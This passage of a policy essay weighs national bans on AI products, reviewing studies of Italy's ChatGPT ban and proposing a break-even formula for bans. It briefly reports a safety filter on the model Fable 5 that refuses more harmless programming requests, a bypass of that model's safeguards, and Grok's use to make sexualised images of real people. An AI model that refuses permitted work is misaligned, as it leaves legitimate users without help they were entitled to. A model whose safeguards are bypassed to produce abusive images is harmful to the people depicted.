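Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the earlier study's short window, arguing that four days cannot capture the cycles of software projects. But when they kept only the first week of the ban, almost exactly the period the earlier study covers, the loss got bigger, which counts against their explanation. The difference must come from what the two teams measured, whom they compared or how they set the baseline.

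The measure probably explains part of it. A programmer who saves one change in a day instead of five looks equally productive in a yes-or-no measure but 80 per cent less productive in a count. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report that counts gave them broadly similar results, so the measure cannot explain all of it. The baseline may matter too. Four days in late March give little evidence of what is normal, while an eight-week baseline allows more time for other events to make the countries diverge.

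It is also unclear what any of these numbers mean. About 90 per cent of the contributions that Bonabi and colleagues counted are saved changes, and programmers differ a lot in how often they save. In a student thesis, Wiedmann found 12 per cent more GitHub activity among Italian users with an organisation during the ban, and took it as a sign that they were less efficient and needed more attempts to get the code right. In the 2024 paper, more activity counts as more output. Either interpretation may be correct, and GitHub's log does not show which.

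Two findings in the longer study are hard to explain by dependence alone. The loss was clear in the first week, absent in the second and third, and faint in the fourth. The newest users were also still about 8.5 per cent below their old level in the month after ChatGPT returned. The study attributes this to lasting disruption to their work, but something else about Italian newcomers that spring could have produced the same pattern.

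The studies also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available in Italy. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude until May 2024, so few programmers could have switched to them. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, kept working.

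Together, the studies suggest that the ban reduced the average programmer's output by between zero and about 10% for a few weeks. The chatbot was then four months old and often wrong about code. Models now write much of the code at some companies, so a four-week ban would reduce output far more today.

### Analysts, share prices and hotel reviews

Financial analysts give a cleaner comparison, because analysts inside and outside Italy cover the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied 177 analysts who followed 112 Italian firms. About a third of the analysts were in Italy, judging by the country codes of their office phones. During the ban, the likelihood that an analyst in Italy would issue a forecast for a firm in a given month fell by 10.9 per cent relative to foreign analysts following the same firm. News about the firm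 would have reached both groups, so the gap probably comes from something specific to working in Italy that month.

The spread between buying and selling prices of Italian shares also widened, as it had when regulators banned short selling. It widened more for firms that few analysts followed, and less for firms with many foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT. One would expect this pattern if small local investors had been using ChatGPT to understand company news.

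*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published two years later, also tests the mechanism. Software that estimates how much of a text AI has written detected less AI use in reports by analysts in Italy during the ban, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted work, which makes a coincidence less likely.

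The 2023 version also reports that Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI lost around 9 per cent of their value relative to other firms during the ban, in a comparison with 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian market as a whole did not move measurably. A month without ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the loss, because the shares should then have recovered when it came back, and Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the following two months. They suggest that investors had begun to worry about Italian regulation in the longer run. Bad news at a few large companies could also have contributed, since the calculation gives them more weight.

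Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France, and concluded that people write more reviews on desktop computers when they have access to ChatGPT. It is debatable whether travellers are worse off with fewer AI-assisted reviews.

### The harm nobody measured

These studies examine the ban's economic effects, but none estimates how far it addressed the Italian authority's complaints about training data, false statements and children's access. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that policymakers should consider the economic cost before imposing such bans. That is reasonable advice, but their data cannot show whether this ban was worth its cost.

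The harm is difficult to measure partly because it is spread thinly across many people, and a person whose details went into a training set may never notice. But researchers could have measured some of it by surveying how many Italian children used ChatGPT before and after the ban, or by asking the chatbot about a sample of private individuals and checking the answers. For Grok, several groups counted the sexualised images, but there seems to be no study of what ordinary users in Indonesia lost during the 22 days without it.

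The national ban also had limited effect on some of the harms, because the training had already happened and ChatGPT still answered questions about Italians for users in France.

### A break-even rule

An authority never has complete figures, but it can work out how sure it needs to be. Suppose it is considering a ban of *T* days. The ban is worth it if

*T*(*p*·*a*·*h* − *b*·*c*) > *F*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ban that nobody evades | Ban that misusers evade |
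|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | Length of the ban in days | 25 | 25 |
| *h* | Daily harm, if the product is as harmful as feared | 10 | 10 |
| *c* | Daily benefit to legitimate users | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | Share of harmful use that the ban stops | 1 | 0.3 |
| *b* | Share of legitimate use that the ban stops | 1 | 0.9 |
| *F* | One-off costs, such as legal work and lost time while users switch | 5 | 5 |
| *p* | Chance that the product is as harmful as feared | must exceed 0.12 | must exceed about 0.37 |

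The numbers are an illustration in arbitrary units and describe no real product. Each day, the ban prevents *a*·*h* of harm if the fears are right, so on average it prevents *p*·*a*·*h*. It also destroys *b*·*c* of benefit, whether or not the fears are right. Over *T* days the difference has to cover the one-off costs. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*F*/*T* + *b*·*c*) / (*a*·*h*).

If nobody can evade the ban, the threshold is (0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.12, so about a one-in-eight chance that the fears are right is enough to justify it. If determined misusers find a way round the ban and ordinary users mostly do not, the threshold roughly triples to (0.2 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.37, even though the product is just as dangerous.

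A leaky ban can still be worthwhile under this rule. If half of the misusers and half of the legitimate users get round the ban, the threshold is (0.2 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.14, hardly different from that for a ban without leaks, because evasion by the general public reduces the harm a ban does about as much as its benefit. Leaks weaken the case for a ban when misusers evade it more often than legitimate users do.

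The same reasoning favours narrow orders. If an order switches off a single feature and so stops 80 per cent of the harmful use but only 10 per cent of the legitimate use, the threshold falls to (0.2 + 0.1) / 8, or about 0.04. This supports ordering X to disable the editing of real people's photographs instead of blocking Grok. The network blocks came close to the reverse, since they left Grok working on X, where most of the abuse took place. Judged only by the use they stopped, the blocks would have needed very strong evidence to justify them. The better defence is that they put pressure on the company.

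Both *a* and *b* should also account for substitutes. If a misuser switches to another undressing app, the ban has not stopped that harm. Anthropic argued in 2026 that other public models could produce what the bypass of Fable 5 had produced. If that was right, *a* was close to zero however completely the company shut the model down. Substitutes also reduce the loss to legitimate users, since a programmer with Copilot lost less than one without it.

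When an authority considers extending a ban, it has already incurred *F* and cannot get it back, so only the daily balance matters. In the second column of the illustration, that lowers the threshold from 0.37 to 0.30, so an authority can be right to continue a ban that it would not have started on the same evidence. If *p* is below 0.30, each further day makes things worse, and no ban could last long enough to make up for *F*. At a *p* of 0.4, a ban makes up for *F* after about 17 days.

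Of these numbers, *a* has the least evidence behind it, because no study of an AI ban seems to have measured how many of the people causing the harm stopped. The Italian studies give some idea of *b* and *c* for particular professions, and the image counts give some idea of *h* for Grok.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every day alike, but harm can rise or fall quickly. With Grok, it peaked in the first days of January and had dropped before the first government acted. An authority in that position should use the harm it expects from tomorrow onwards, which may be a small fraction of the harm reported in the news. If a product's user numbers keep doubling, the authority should use a figure higher than today's harm.

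It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Depending on how each loss is valued, a small loss of convenience for a thousand users can outweigh the harm to one woman when a fake nude picture of her reaches her employer. Many people would refuse that trade however large the total, and the law often does too, by giving the woman a right that does not depend on how useful others find the tool.

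Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because a daily figure for *h* can easily miss the damage that a copied image keeps doing for years. If each day's harm causes an equal amount of damage later, *h* in the illustration doubles to 20, and the two thresholds halve to 0.06 and 0.18.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a further reason to be careful with irreversible choices. They considered whether to build on wilderness whose value is uncertain. Building is irreversible, but land left alone can still be built on later. If better information is on its way, being able to decide later has value, which a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The case for building therefore has to be stronger than that comparison suggests, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

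Letting a harmful product spread can be hard to undo, like building on wilderness, while a short ban can keep the choice open, like leaving the land alone. But a ban can also be final if a small company runs out of money or its users settle with a rival. The argument for waiting also assumes that the authority will get the same information whether or not it bans the product. A ban may prevent the authority from collecting evidence that use would have produced, and waiting gains nothing unless somebody investigates in the meantime. South Korea's regulator investigated during its pause and found out where DeepSeek was sending people's questions.

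Finally, the rule covers only the period of the ban, although the changes a company makes to get its product back can last much longer. Even a modest fix can be worth more than the ban itself. Suppose the ban in the second column of the illustration leads to a fix that removes a tenth of the daily harm for 100 days after it ends. This adds 100 × *p* × 1 to the benefits and lowers the threshold from 0.37 to about 0.16.

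Only fixes that the company would not have made anyway belong in this sum, which excludes most of what xAI promised the Philippines. Fixes can also make the product worse for legitimate users. Anthropic's new filter on Fable 5, for example, blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. If such a fix reduced legitimate users' benefit by a twentieth for the same 100 days, the loss would be 5 units, as much as all the one-off costs of the ban, and the threshold would rise back to about 0.19.
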